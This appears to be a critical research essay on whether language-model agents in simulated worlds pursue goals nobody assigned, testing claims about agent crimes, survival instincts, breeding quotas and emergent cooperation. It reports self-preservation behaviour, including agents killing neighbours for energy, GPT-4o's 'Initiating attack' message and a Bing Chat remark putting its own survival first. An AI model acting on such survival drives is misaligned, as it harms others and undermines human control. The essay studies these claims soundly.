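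Unplanned behaviour can be a plain failure. The GPT-5-mini agents departed furthest from what the designers had asked for. They cast no votes, although the constitution makes voting a duty, and they did not keep themselves alive, although the prompt urges agents to act and warns that they will die without energy. No role, tool or reward encouraged this behaviour, so it was as unplanned as Mira's vote. Nobody has presented it as a sign of hidden purposes, and rightly so, because the model probably coped badly with a long prompt and more than 120 tools.

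### If every town had the same prompt, can the prompt be to blame?

Defenders of the study can reasonably answer such an audit by pointing out that all five towns used the same prompt, roles and tools, so these can't explain why the Claude town had no crimes and the Gemini town had 683. Towns also differed within a single role. Kade, the agent whose job is to take risks, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, while 3.6 per cent of Kade's actions in the Grok town were violations.

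The difference between two towns may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or a model setting. The prompt names the model that powers each agent, so a Grok agent may act in line with what its training text contained about the name Grok. The Grok agents also used a version of their model labelled "non-reasoning", which answers without first working through the problem in writing. Neither factor seems likely to account for a gap as large as the one between 0 and 683, so the reply mostly stands, though it depends on how far one reported run per town can be trusted.

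Giving every model the same prompt makes it possible to compare them. Angelo (2026), in *Fortune*, reported the study as such a comparison, with a headline that called Claude the safest and said Grok committed 180 crimes. But identical prompts can't show whether the agents came up with the crimes themselves. If the shared prompt suggested crime, the suggestion wouldn't explain why some models acted on it and others didn't, but it might still be the reason any of them did.

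Researchers could test this by rerunning the towns without the suggestive lines. For example, they could delete punching and intimidation from the list of ways to restore Influence and change nothing else. If the Grok agents still commit about 180 crimes in four days, the line contributed little, and the explanation must be the model, the roles or the tools. If they commit 20, most of the violence depended on the line, and the experiment shows how readily Grok takes up a suggestion that Claude declines. That would still matter for safety, but it would not show that agents turn violent of their own accord.

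This test would show little in the Claude world, because the count there is already zero and can't fall. Researchers would instead have to strengthen the suggestions and see whether the agents ever acted on them.

Researchers should test several lines separately, since removing them all at once wouldn't show which one mattered. They could rewrite the roles so that Anchor mediates conflicts instead of manufacturing them. They could cut the arson tool's exception for vengeful characters and leave only the ban. They could also remove the name of the model. Each change should replace the old text with neutral text of similar length, because a deletion can remove more than the suggestion. In TerraLingua, deleting the paragraph on motivation also removed a hint about artifacts.

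Each version of the prompt would need several runs, because the totals varied between runs of the same town and the researchers haven't published by how much. The runs needn't all last 15 days, since the Grok agents were fighting on the first day and the researchers report that the towns had diverged within a week. Running four models on two versions of the prompt, with five seven-day runs for each combination, would take 280 simulated days, compared with 75 for the five towns in the published comparison.

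The most revealing change would be to remove the arson tool but leave Mira and Flora with their grievances. They might only complain on the billboard. But if they persuaded the town to pass a law closing the buildings they hated, or found another way to put those buildings out of use that the designers hadn't thought of, the behaviour would belong in the bottom row of the table.

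## What "goal-directed" means and how to test for it

Behaviour is goal-directed when it adapts to circumstances to keep bringing about the same outcome. For example, Mira and Flora's behaviour would be goal-directed if they found another way to close buildings without the arson tool.

An agent can meet this definition without feelings or awareness, but some behaviour that looks purposeful does not meet it. An agent with a habit repeats an action whether or not it still achieves anything. One that copies its neighbour goes wherever the neighbour goes, and one that moves at random will sometimes keep to one direction for a while. The hardest case is a language model playing a character, because the character may have goals, and a model that plays it well will act on them.

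### Nine steps out of ten

Imagine an agent in a corridor with food at the right-hand end. Of its next ten steps, nine go right and one goes left.

One hypothesis is that the agent seeks food and steps towards it 90 per cent of the time. The probability of a particular sequence of ten steps, nine towards the food and one away, is then 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387. If the agent flipped a fair coin at every step, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The sequence is therefore about 40 times more likely under the food hypothesis.

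This figure overstates the evidence, because the 90 per cent comes from the same sequence it is supposed to explain. If every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent were equally likely beforehand, the ratio would drop to about 9. The evidence is also weaker if the sequence was picked out of many. A coin-flipping agent takes at least nine of ten steps towards the food about once in 93 tries, so among 1,000 such agents about 11 would do it. A search through a long log will therefore probably find a walk that looks purposeful, even if the agents move at random.

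A bigger problem is the rival hypothesis that the agent simply goes right 90 per cent of the time, which gives the sequence exactly the same probability. Watching more steps in the same corridor wouldn't help, because both hypotheses give every step there the same probability.

Moving the food to the left-hand end quickly distinguishes the two hypotheses. Each step to the left is now nine times more likely if the agent seeks food than if it prefers going right. If nine of its first ten steps are to the left, those steps are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more likely under the food hypothesis. The test works only if the agent can see that the food has moved, because a food-seeker with out-of-date information would also keep walking right.

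Researchers can also block the direct path but leave a way round, or make the food worthless. With a language-model agent, they can change the wording but keep the rules the same, for example by replacing "food", "energy" and "die" with "tiles", "balance" and "stop".

| Explanation | The food moves | A wall blocks the path | The food stops giving energy | The wording changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
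| Seeks energy | Follows the food | Finds a way round | Stops going there once it notices | No change |
| Prefers going right | Keeps going right | Keeps pushing right | No change | No change |
| Copies a neighbour | Follows the neighbour | Follows the neighbour | Follows the neighbour | No change |
| Moves at random | No pattern | No pattern | No pattern | No pattern |
| Plays a hungry character | Follows the food | Finds a way round | Depends on the story | May change a great deal |

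An agent that is only copying its neighbour is easy to detect by removing the neighbour. An agent playing a hungry character is much harder to detect, because it can pass the first two tests as well as an agent that is seeking food. The tests can also miss a real goal, because an agent that wants the food may fail to get round a wall if it navigates poorly.

### Dennett's stance

Does an agent that passes the tests really want the food? The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued influentially that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this taking the intentional stance. On this view, we can say the agent wants the food if that correctly predicts where it goes when the food moves, even if we haven't found the goal inside the agent.

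The main objection is that successful prediction rarely identifies a single goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may or may not still run if it could only eat the cheese later. Several accounts of its goal may predict everything it has done so far. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score measures how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

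This seems right, but observers rarely need a complete account of what an agent wants. To find out whether an agent will rob a neighbour when food is close by, they can look for a test for which the competing descriptions give different predictions, as they did when they moved the food in the corridor.

### A formula for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. An observer first proposes a goal by giving each outcome a score, known as its utility. The method then predicts how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of success. For each level, it uses the most random behaviour that would still earn the right average utility, so as to assume as little as possible about the agent. MEG measures how much better the best of these predictions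 fits the agent's choices than random guessing does:

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

π is the agent's actual behaviour, U is the proposed utility and m is one of the predictions. m(a | s) is the probability under m of the action a that the agent took in situation s, and n is the number of actions available to the agent. Σ sums over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the agent tends to do.

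One can treat each step in the corridor as a separate choice between two directions. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.9 to a step towards the food. Each of the nine steps towards it adds ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59, and the one step away subtracts 1.61. The total is 3.68, about the natural logarithm of 40, so MEG is the same comparison with coin-flipping on a logarithmic scale.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse whose cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always went right would score zero, because it would find the cheese only half the time. The example therefore includes the moving-food test. In a corridor where the food never moved, MEG would give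 the same score to an agent that seeks food and one that prefers going right.

MacDermott and colleagues also calculated MEG for agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. Enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the score of an agent that headed for it perfectly, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Likewise, an agent that stays alive where food is everywhere gives weaker evidence that it is trying to survive than one that stays alive in a famine.

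Calculating the measure requires running different behaviours in the world, so a published log isn't enough. The result depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If these include the agent's own actions, any agent that acts without randomness can get the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

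The most serious objection for worlds with many agents is that each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this by adding a second mouse. If the mice are competing and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. One method for solving such problems becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. For 20 agents that talk, trade and steal, an exact calculation is probably hopeless.

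Rajcic and Søgaard instead recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in multi-agent simulations, without assuming that a goal inside the agent causes it. This supports building worlds like TerraLingua, but observers must still decide which patterns of behaviour count as pursuing a goal. The corridor tests at least make that choice explicit by comparing two or three named explanations.

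### Is the model playing a part?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a different explanation of why language models appear to have goals. A language model learns to predict how a text continues. If the text so far describes a character, such as a helpful assistant or a creature about to starve, the most likely continuation is something that character would write or do.

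Shanahan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They see no hidden wish to live behind such a remark. Nearly all the first-person dialogue in a model's training text comes from humans, who have bodies and fear death, and the text also includes many stories about machines that attack people to protect themselves.

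They add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare it to a player in 20 questions who never picks an object. The model answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and when the human gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the human regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

A common objection is that playing a part can do as much harm as having a goal. An agent that loses 20 energy to a thief loses the same amount whether the thief has a goal or is playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and warn that a model playing someone desperate to survive could be dangerous if it had access to email or a bank account. They also say their account covers models before the additional training that makes them helpful, and that it is unclear how well it applies afterwards. Every agent in the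 recent simulated worlds uses a model that has had this training.

The role-play account also fits opposite behaviours equally well, so it doesn't help predict which will happen. An agent that attacks its neighbour could be playing a ruthless survivor, and one that gives away its last energy could be playing a saint.

But the comparison with 20 questions suggests a test. Researchers could save a world just before an agent's turn and run that turn 20 times. If being2 tried to get energy in 19 of the 20 runs, whether by stealing, foraging or begging, its aim at that moment would be fairly stable. If it robbed being12 in some runs, befriended it in others and wrote a poem in the rest, the one theft in the log would be weak evidence of being2's goal.

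### The corridor tests on a real model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests much like those in the corridor. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a maze, and showed it the whole map. They then reflected the maze, rotated it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, which is strong evidence against a simple preference for one direction.

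Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. If they are right, an association from training can draw an agent towards something else even when it has one clearly stated goal.

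The researchers also trained a second program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it recovered a blurred map with the rough positions of the agent and the goal. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But altering the internal activity in a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour, so the researchers can't yet say that the map causes the moves.

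The researchers gave the agents a goal in their instructions, so the study shows how to test for a goal but leaves open whether agents adopt goals by themselves. They showed the agents the full map because language-model agents, including leading ones, had done badly in mazes they could see only part of. In TerraLingua and most similar worlds, agents see only their surroundings, so an agent may fail a test there because it is lost, not because it lacks the goal.

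### Attack, share or starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) is the best-known test of whether language-model agents act to survive. It places agents on a 30-by-30 grid resembling Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for sugar. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and each energy source provides 50. Agents can talk, reproduce, share energy, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

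The harshest test placed two agents side by side with 20 energy each and no energy sources. Since standing still uses 1 energy per step, killing the other agent could extend an agent's life by at most about 20 steps. The test was run on eight models, then repeated with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

In a separate test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed poison in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model's agents attacked, shared or carried out the lethal task.

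| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared | Carried out the lethal task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

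All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the paper's averages and spreads also fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83 per cent would then be five trials out of six, and its 17 per cent one out of six. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. So the differences between models are suggestive, but the exact rates mean little.

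Some attackers gave reasons, including one that sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami call the results the first empirical evidence for "genuine survival instincts" in language-model agents. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their table doesn't support this very well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

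The first claim has a similar problem. The paper counts attacking as self-preservation, sharing as protecting others and reproducing as a survival strategy, and then concludes that every model showed some form of survival-oriented behaviour. Ignoring food seems to be the only thing an agent could have done that would have counted against this conclusion.

A narrower hypothesis is that an agent tries to keep itself alive. Of the eight models, GPT-4o fits this best, because its agents usually attacked when starving and usually avoided the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents killed for energy in half their trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents usually gave energy away while starving, yet avoided the poison in two thirds of trials. Each model could still be described as consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, might put instructions above its own survival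 and its own survival above a stranger's. But survival would then be one of several considerations, weighted differently in each model, rather than a shared instinct.

### What the poison task measured

With a safe path, seven of the eight models always carried out the task, so the drop to 33 per cent for three of them is a real change in behaviour, if the small sample can be trusted. The eighth, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded only 50 per cent of the time on the safe path, so its failures may have had little to do with the poison.

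Agents may have refused because they wanted to live, or because they wanted the treasure, which an agent that dies on the way can't collect. On the safe path, agents that carried out the task typically moved 14 squares north. In the poison version, the three models with perfect compliance averaged less than 7, although the treasure was in the same place, so their agents may well have died halfway. If so, the "compliant" agents failed to deliver anything, and the ones that refused were at least right about the danger.

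Researchers could separate the two motives by letting the poison act slowly. If agents knew they would reach the treasure and then die, only a concern for survival would give them reason to refuse. If they knew they would die before reaching it, refusing would make sense under either motive.

More generally, MacDermott and colleagues proved that when an agent can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG score is at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. An agent that needs energy to finish a text may therefore look as though its goal is energy.

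### Were the agents given a survival goal?

The main strength of the study is that Masumori and Ikegami didn't instruct their agents to survive. But their prompt mentions death, says that killing others is a way to get their energy, and reports each agent's age as "steps survived". It also asks for the agent's "thoughts and feelings" every turn. On the scale of planning used earlier for arson and theft, killing was a named tool that the world's mechanics rewarded. The researchers report that the agents behaved similarly when the prompt said "attack" without "kill", but they give no figures.

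*TerraLingua* goes further by telling each agent that it is a living being. *The Energy Society* (2026) goes furthest. It tells agents outright that survival is their primary motivation, so an agent that tries to stay alive there is following instructions. Agents earn energy by doing jobs and use it with every token they write, and they can donate energy even to agents that have already run out.

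Agents told only the rules fall somewhere in between. A person who learns that a button causes death doesn't need to be told not to press it, and text written by people reflects this. A model trained on such text may treat "you die at zero" as a reason to avoid zero. Masumori and Ikegami explain their results in much the same way. So the prompt described a situation in which the model's training makes that goal the obvious one, though it probably didn't state the goal.

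The game sentence was meant to clarify this. The researchers think GPT-4o's attacks became rarer because its aggression came from a real survival instinct, which a game didn't trigger. That is possible, since people who want to live also don't mind dying in a game. But a model playing a part would change its behaviour too, because the sentence gives it a different part. A better test would keep the stakes the same and change only the story, for instance by describing an account that closes permanently when its balance reaches zero.

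An even better test would remove the survival benefit of killing. The prompt could say that an agent whose energy reaches zero wakes up elsewhere with full energy and its memory intact. An agent that cared about survival would then have little reason to kill. If it killed as often as before, the words "attack" and "energy" would be a more likely explanation than a wish to survive.

No one appears to have directly replicated the study. Several later papers put language models under survival pressure, but with different designs. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) ran 11 models through 13-round simulations, using one system prompt throughout. *You Only Align Once* (2026) also uses a Sugarscape world, with 100 agents that need both sugar and spice. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half spice, so they depend on trade, and an agent that attacked a neighbour would lose a trading partner.

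In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), models choose between two options and give both the "superficial thoughts" they would show users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. A second model then judges whether self-preservation drove the decision. The prompt tells the model to write private thoughts as if it had something to hide, so a selfish answer may show only that the model followed the format. None of these designs can show whether GPT-4o would again attack five times out of six.

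### A few turns or several days

Even a clear goal may last only as long as the situation that produces it. A hungry agent in the Sugarscape world reads its energy level every turn. It could search for food for 1,000 steps without remembering anything, because each prompt gives the model the same reason to search. Its behaviour would be persistent, but it would not carry a goal from one turn to the next.

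Isabella's party in Smallville was different because the intention came from her memory stream, not from anything in the cafe. A memory file can therefore preserve a goal that the surroundings wouldn't suggest. Unlike the player in 20 questions, an agent that has written down which object it picked, or which neighbour it means to rob, starts later turns from that commitment.

But repeated text isn't enough to show a lasting goal. Masumori and Ikegami print the memory of an agent with 343 energy and ten energy sources in view. Its last three entries all describe "adaptive exploration" in nearly the same words, yet on the next turn the agent stood still. It may have been sensibly saving energy. It may also have been copying its own notes, since a model is likely to repeat a sentence that already appears three times in its input.

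Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, built a world to study how such files change. Its 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, compete for water on a grid. Each agent has two descriptions of its own values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One is permanent, and the other starts as a copy that the agent may rewrite when enough important memories have built up. Both appear in the agent's prompt every turn.

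Agents rarely rewrote their descriptions in short runs. Five of the 25 agents did so within 40 steps with the lowest threshold for reflection, and only one did with the highest. In longer runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent, Seraveth, wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

Ng and colleagues warn that such statements don't show a lasting change in values or conduct. In one run, for example, an agent called Hale revised its description five times, eventually calling itself capable of self-deception, and never completed a trade. The prompt for reflection also shows the old and new descriptions side by side and leaves the agent to decide whether it has changed, which may encourage it to write about change. The researchers suggest checking whether a rewritten description predicts what the agent does later, including outside the simulation.

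Swapping the files of two agents halfway through a run would test more directly what the file contributes. If Isabella stopped planning the party and the agent who received her file began inviting people to the cafe, the goal would have come from the file. If Isabella kept planning the party with the other agent's memories, the goal must have come from somewhere else, such as her role in the prompt or the replies of friends who still expected to come. Swapping the files of two hungry agents would probably change little, because both would keep looking for food.

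## Cooperation, rules and projects that nobody assigned

Researchers can test one agent's goal by moving its food or swapping its memory file, but a group has no memory file. It consists of its members, the texts they have written and the world around them. The definition of goal-directed behaviour still applies. A group pursues an aim if its members adjust their actions to keep producing the same outcome, even when circumstances or membership change. The aim is unassigned if nobody gave it to the group or to any member.

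Suppose ten agents keep a village granary full, and a researcher secretly removes half the grain. If agents that were busy elsewhere bring grain until the granary is full and then stop, the group is responding to how much grain is in the granary. The evidence for this would be stronger if the usual suppliers had died and other agents took over.

On an ordinary day, a full granary could have simpler causes. Each agent may carry grain because its neighbour does, in which case it would continue after the granary was full. The agents may be following a rule on an old sign that everyone must bring one sack a day, however full the granary is. Or all ten may use the same model and read the same prompt, and each may have independently thought of storing grain.

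Researchers can easily underestimate how often language-model agents arrive at the same idea independently. If a prompt leads a model to propose cooperation nine times out of ten, about 27 of 30 agents will propose it before they communicate, and the log will look like a consensus. Researchers can check for this by putting each agent alone in a copy of the world and counting how many still propose cooperation.

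A group of agents may have a shared aim even if they follow an inherited text, such as a sign. The sign may preserve that aim from one generation to the next, much as a memory file can preserve a single agent's aim. If the aim is to keep the granary stocked, the test is whether agents depart from the sign when following it would leave the granary empty.

### A village with a goal but no job list

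*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, describes an early attempt to study such questions at scale. Its agents used the language model GPT-4o and operated in Minecraft, a game in which players mine, farm and build. Each agent ran ten modules at once, including one for interpreting other agents. A central controller made the main decisions to keep an agent's words consistent with its actions, so that it would not, for example, promise a neighbour a pickaxe while walking off to explore.

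Altera's announcement, *What is Project Sid?*, mentions simulating "even thousands of agents together", but the technical report gives results from smaller simulations. Altera ran 50 agents for over four hours, or 12 days of game time. The report's results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents, because runs with more than 1,000 overloaded the server and sometimes left agents unresponsive.

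In the experiment on specialised roles, the researchers put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. The agents had the same personality and shared one community goal, to survive together and "create an efficient Minecraft Village". They knew where to find the farm, the minerals and the forest, but nobody assigned them jobs. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent wrote itself a new social goal, based partly on what it believed the others intended. The researchers later used GPT-4o to infer each agent's role from these goals.

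The study found agents working as farmers, miners, engineers, guards and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles. Without the module for interpreting others, agents were more alike and did not keep their roles. This is evidence against imitation, because copying should have made the agents with the module more similar than those without it.

The agents may have been filling gaps in the village's workforce, which would come close to pursuing a group aim. But describing different neighbours to each agent also makes the prompts more varied, and varied prompts tend to produce varied goals. Removing all the farmers halfway through would help separate these explanations, because if the agents were filling gaps, some of those remaining should take up farming. Altera did not report such a test.

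The agents' actions in the game mostly matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds, guards and builders crafted fences, and artists picked flowers. Altera's claim that most actions belonged to a single role is less well supported, because its chart rescales the count of each action across roles. If one guard crafted one iron pickaxe and nobody else made any, the chart would show that only guards crafted iron pickaxes, but not that it happened just once.

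In this experiment, the designers set the aim and the agents worked out who would do what. Their roles followed the wording of the aim. When the researchers asked for a martial village, agents became scouts and strategists, and when they asked for an artistic one, agents became curators and collectors.

### A tax, a vote and a planted religion

The designers supplied much more in Altera's experiment on rules. They wrote a constitution that taxed each agent about 20 per cent of its goods. Every two minutes, 25 ordinary agents received a signal to pay and had 20 seconds to put items in a community chest. Three other agents, called influencers, argued for or against taxes. An election manager turned the agents' feedback into amendments, held a vote and updated the constitution ten minutes into the 20-minute run.

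Before the vote, agents paid roughly what the law required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. In the most informative control, the constitution was frozen while the influencers kept arguing, and payments did not change. The influencers therefore seem to have changed payments by getting the law changed, rather than by persuading agents to ignore it.

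The agents followed a rule and responded to persuasion, but they didn't invent the tax, the ballot or the dispute. Altera's researchers present the experiment as a step towards societies that write their own laws.

The religion in the 500-agent run came from the designers too. They placed 20 priests in one town and gave them a strong motive to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one.

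This measure counted an agent as a convert even if it was mocking the Spaghetti Monster. Once counted, an agent stayed a convert, so the total could never fall. The total was still rising after two hours, which shows that the words kept reaching new agents but gives little evidence of belief.

The topics that agents favoured in each town are a better candidate for unplanned behaviour. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed ecology, while those in Clearwater talked about pranks. The designers had chosen neither theme, but a language model had generated the residents' personalities at random. With only one run, the interest in ecology in Woodhaven could have come from a few residents who happened to start with it.

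Altera's researchers acknowledge that their simulation cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing, because their agents use models trained on human knowledge. They also say their agents lack robust drives towards survival, curiosity and community.

### Cooperation from the first step

TerraLingua sets no community goal, yet its agents immediately offered to cooperate. At step 0 of one run, being0 said it was there "to explore and cooperate". In another example from step 0, being10 left a text offering "to help and collaborate". These offers must come from the model and its prompt, because at step 0 the agents had not yet gone hungry, gained experience or inherited a culture. Most versions of the prompt list cooperating, competing and fighting among the things an agent might do.

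In every version of the world, agents gave energy away and helped one another, often more than they acted purely for themselves, while killing, deception and territorial claims were rare. *TerraLingua* links this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. People usually prefer helpful, considerate answers, and a model may continue to act helpfully in a world where nobody has asked it for help.

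The researchers anticipated this bias and added scores for honesty and dominance to the agents' personalities partly to counterbalance it, but cooperation still prevailed. Their explanation is plausible, but they support it by citing earlier work on training and did not test a model without such training. The agents' model is also "distilled", meaning that it learned from a larger model's answers, so it may have acquired the habit from that model.

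Surprisingly, the AI Anthropologist labelled cultural norms most often, at 0.63 per community, in the version where agents couldn't read one another's artifacts. The researchers conclude that norms spread through conversation but didn't last without written records. Alternatively, agents running the same model may have proposed the same norms independently.

### Reading the same texts

The clearest figures on groups are the reading rates for artifacts. On average, 40.64 per cent of agents in a text's own community read it, compared with 5.98 per cent of agents outside it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about ±6 and ±2 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

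A more likely explanation is that the grouping program gave heavy weight to exchanges of artifacts. Distance also matters, because an agent has to reach a text to read it. A fairer comparison would use agents outside the group that lived at the same time as its members and passed equally close to the text.

Some communities wrote texts that divided up work. One artifact, trait_strategies_guide, suggested that agents with high openness explore unknown areas, neurotic agents look after safety and conscientious agents improve routes. It named four agents as examples and summarised other guides from the same community. The designers had supplied the trait categories by including each agent's personality scores in its prompt, but the agents came up with the idea of assigning a job to each trait. To show that the guide organised any work, researchers would need to check whether agents with high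 openness explored more after reading it.

The same question arises over energy sharing. One agent wrote an "energy sharing portal" that directed readers to the existing action for giving energy, so it was more a reminder than a new system. Another agent promised 5 energy to anyone who reported a new food location. This is a more substantial invention because it offers energy in exchange for information. The log of gifts would show whether the agent ever kept its promise.

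At step 398 of one TerraLingua run, an agent said it was collecting food to support "our shared resource pool" under a rotation schedule. TerraLingua has no such pool. An agent that collects food eats it, so the others gain nothing unless it then gives energy away. Counting agents' statements would therefore record a collective project here even if the agent gave no energy away.

### Orders and manifestos

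The most political texts in *TerraLingua* appeared late in a run. At step 2599, a "domination protocol" called for central leadership and the elimination of rival groups. Four steps later, an artifact ordered all beings to report to a hub at (0,6). Agents replied in four texts between steps 2664 and 2707 that entities should seek their own goals and collaborate freely. At step 2790, a new order threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

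The researchers' lists of texts don't name the authors, so this may not have been the struggle between two movements that it looks like. The four manifestos appeared within 43 steps, less than half a lifespan, and repeat almost the same sentence, so one agent could have written them all. The orders to report or comply span 187 steps, longer than any agent can live, so at least two agents wrote them.

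The manifestos' main idea may also come from the prompt, which in six of the eight versions of the world contains the words "free to choose your own goals". The paper doesn't say which version these texts come from. If it was one of the six, an agent that read the order to report to the hub also read a prompt that contradicted it on the same turn, and its manifesto may have been little more than a paraphrase of that prompt. The orders are harder to explain this way, although seven of the eight versions give agents a score for dominance.

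The order would have been hard to follow because each agent counts its own cell as (0,0). An agent that walked to the hub would find that (0,6) was still six cells away. The researchers write that texts about governance had a disproportionate influence on groups, but they don't report whether any agent went to the hub or faced consequences for staying away.

### Six thousand poems

The public version of TerraLingua has produced larger projects, though the evidence for them is Cognizant's own account. On 4 August 2026, the company reported that one lineage had written nearly 6,000 poems, including haiku, sonnets and limericks, over about 28 generations. The founder's descendants had adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS" within roughly 1,650 steps. The founder had a name but an otherwise empty genome, the set of personality scores that children inherit.

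The founder's genome was empty, so a personality score can't have been the source of the first poem. Its name could have been, especially if it was named after a famous poet rather than called something like agent12, but Cognizant doesn't give the name. Visitors who create an agent can also write it a motivational prompt, and Cognizant's description doesn't make clear whether this founder's was blank.

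Copying could account for much of what followed. A language model that has just read several haiku is likely to write another. Parents also choose their children's names. If the poets chose poetic ones, each child would have had a cue on every turn to write poetry.

Cognizant estimates that agents read the poems 127,000 times, or about 21 times per poem, but doesn't say what counts as a reading. If the program counted every turn on which a poem appeared in a prompt, a single agent that kept a poem in its prompt for 21 turns would be enough to give that poem the average number of readings.

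Exposure to poems was evidently not enough to convert every agent, since one in a rival lineage wrote, "Enough poetry. I breed. Reproduction is dominance." Biologists swap newborn animals between families to separate the effects of inheritance and surroundings, and researchers could do the same here. If a poet's child still wrote poems among the breeders, the cause would probably be its name or the scores it inherited, whereas a breeder's child that took up poetry among the poets would probably have been influenced by the texts around it.

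Neither result would show that the family had a common aim. Better evidence would be descendants that noticed when poems disappeared and restored the collection, rather than writing at the same rate as before.

### Breeding quotas and the revolt against them

Cognizant tracked another family for 117 generations. Its members set times for reproduction, imposed quotas and recorded their compliance in entries such as "Genetic duty 1/1". Other agents then rebelled. The two most widely read texts in this culture opposed breeding hierarchies, four agents signed a contract on reproductive consent, and one refused to reproduce "under coercion". According to Cognizant, nobody suggested the quotas or the backlash.

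The designers had at least introduced the idea of reproduction to the agents. In the research version, each agent has a fertility score from 0.5 to 1, and the prompt describes a high score as a "strong reproductive drive". The public world seems to have kept these scores, because Cognizant mentions a childless agent with a score of 0.839. If children still inherit the score, agents that reproduce more will pass on a stronger instruction to reproduce.

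The family line's 117 generations are weak evidence of a shared aim, because the longest line in the archive will consist of members who kept having children, whatever their reasons. This doesn't explain the quotas or the language of duty, so they are more interesting than the line's length.

One rebel wrote, "I was created to breed immortality doctrine. I refuse." Cognizant says the agent had been created to fulfil a mandate but doesn't say whose. If a visitor had given the agent that purpose, then somebody did suggest part of the breeding culture, and the agent was refusing an instruction. If the agent had found the purpose in a parent's text, it was rejecting an inherited one.

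The revolt also follows a familiar plot, since novels about compulsory breeding usually include someone who resists it. Comparing birth rates before and after the manifestos spread would show whether the revolt changed more than what agents wrote. Cognizant reports how widely agents read the manifestos, but not whether births fell.

The company's general conclusion, which is more cautious than its stories, is that populations of agents can produce patterns that are hard to understand from one agent alone. It says the stories don't prove that agents are conscious or are developing human societies. The poems and the quotas support the general conclusion, which would hold even if the families had no aims.

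### Two agents and their research

Akkil and colleagues describe a smaller project in Emergence World's mixed town, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran two residents, Lovely and Kade. On day 12, Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls, looking for a relationship between agents' aggression and their scientific output. Lovely registered four predictions in it, each with a probability so that someone could score them later, and cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade.

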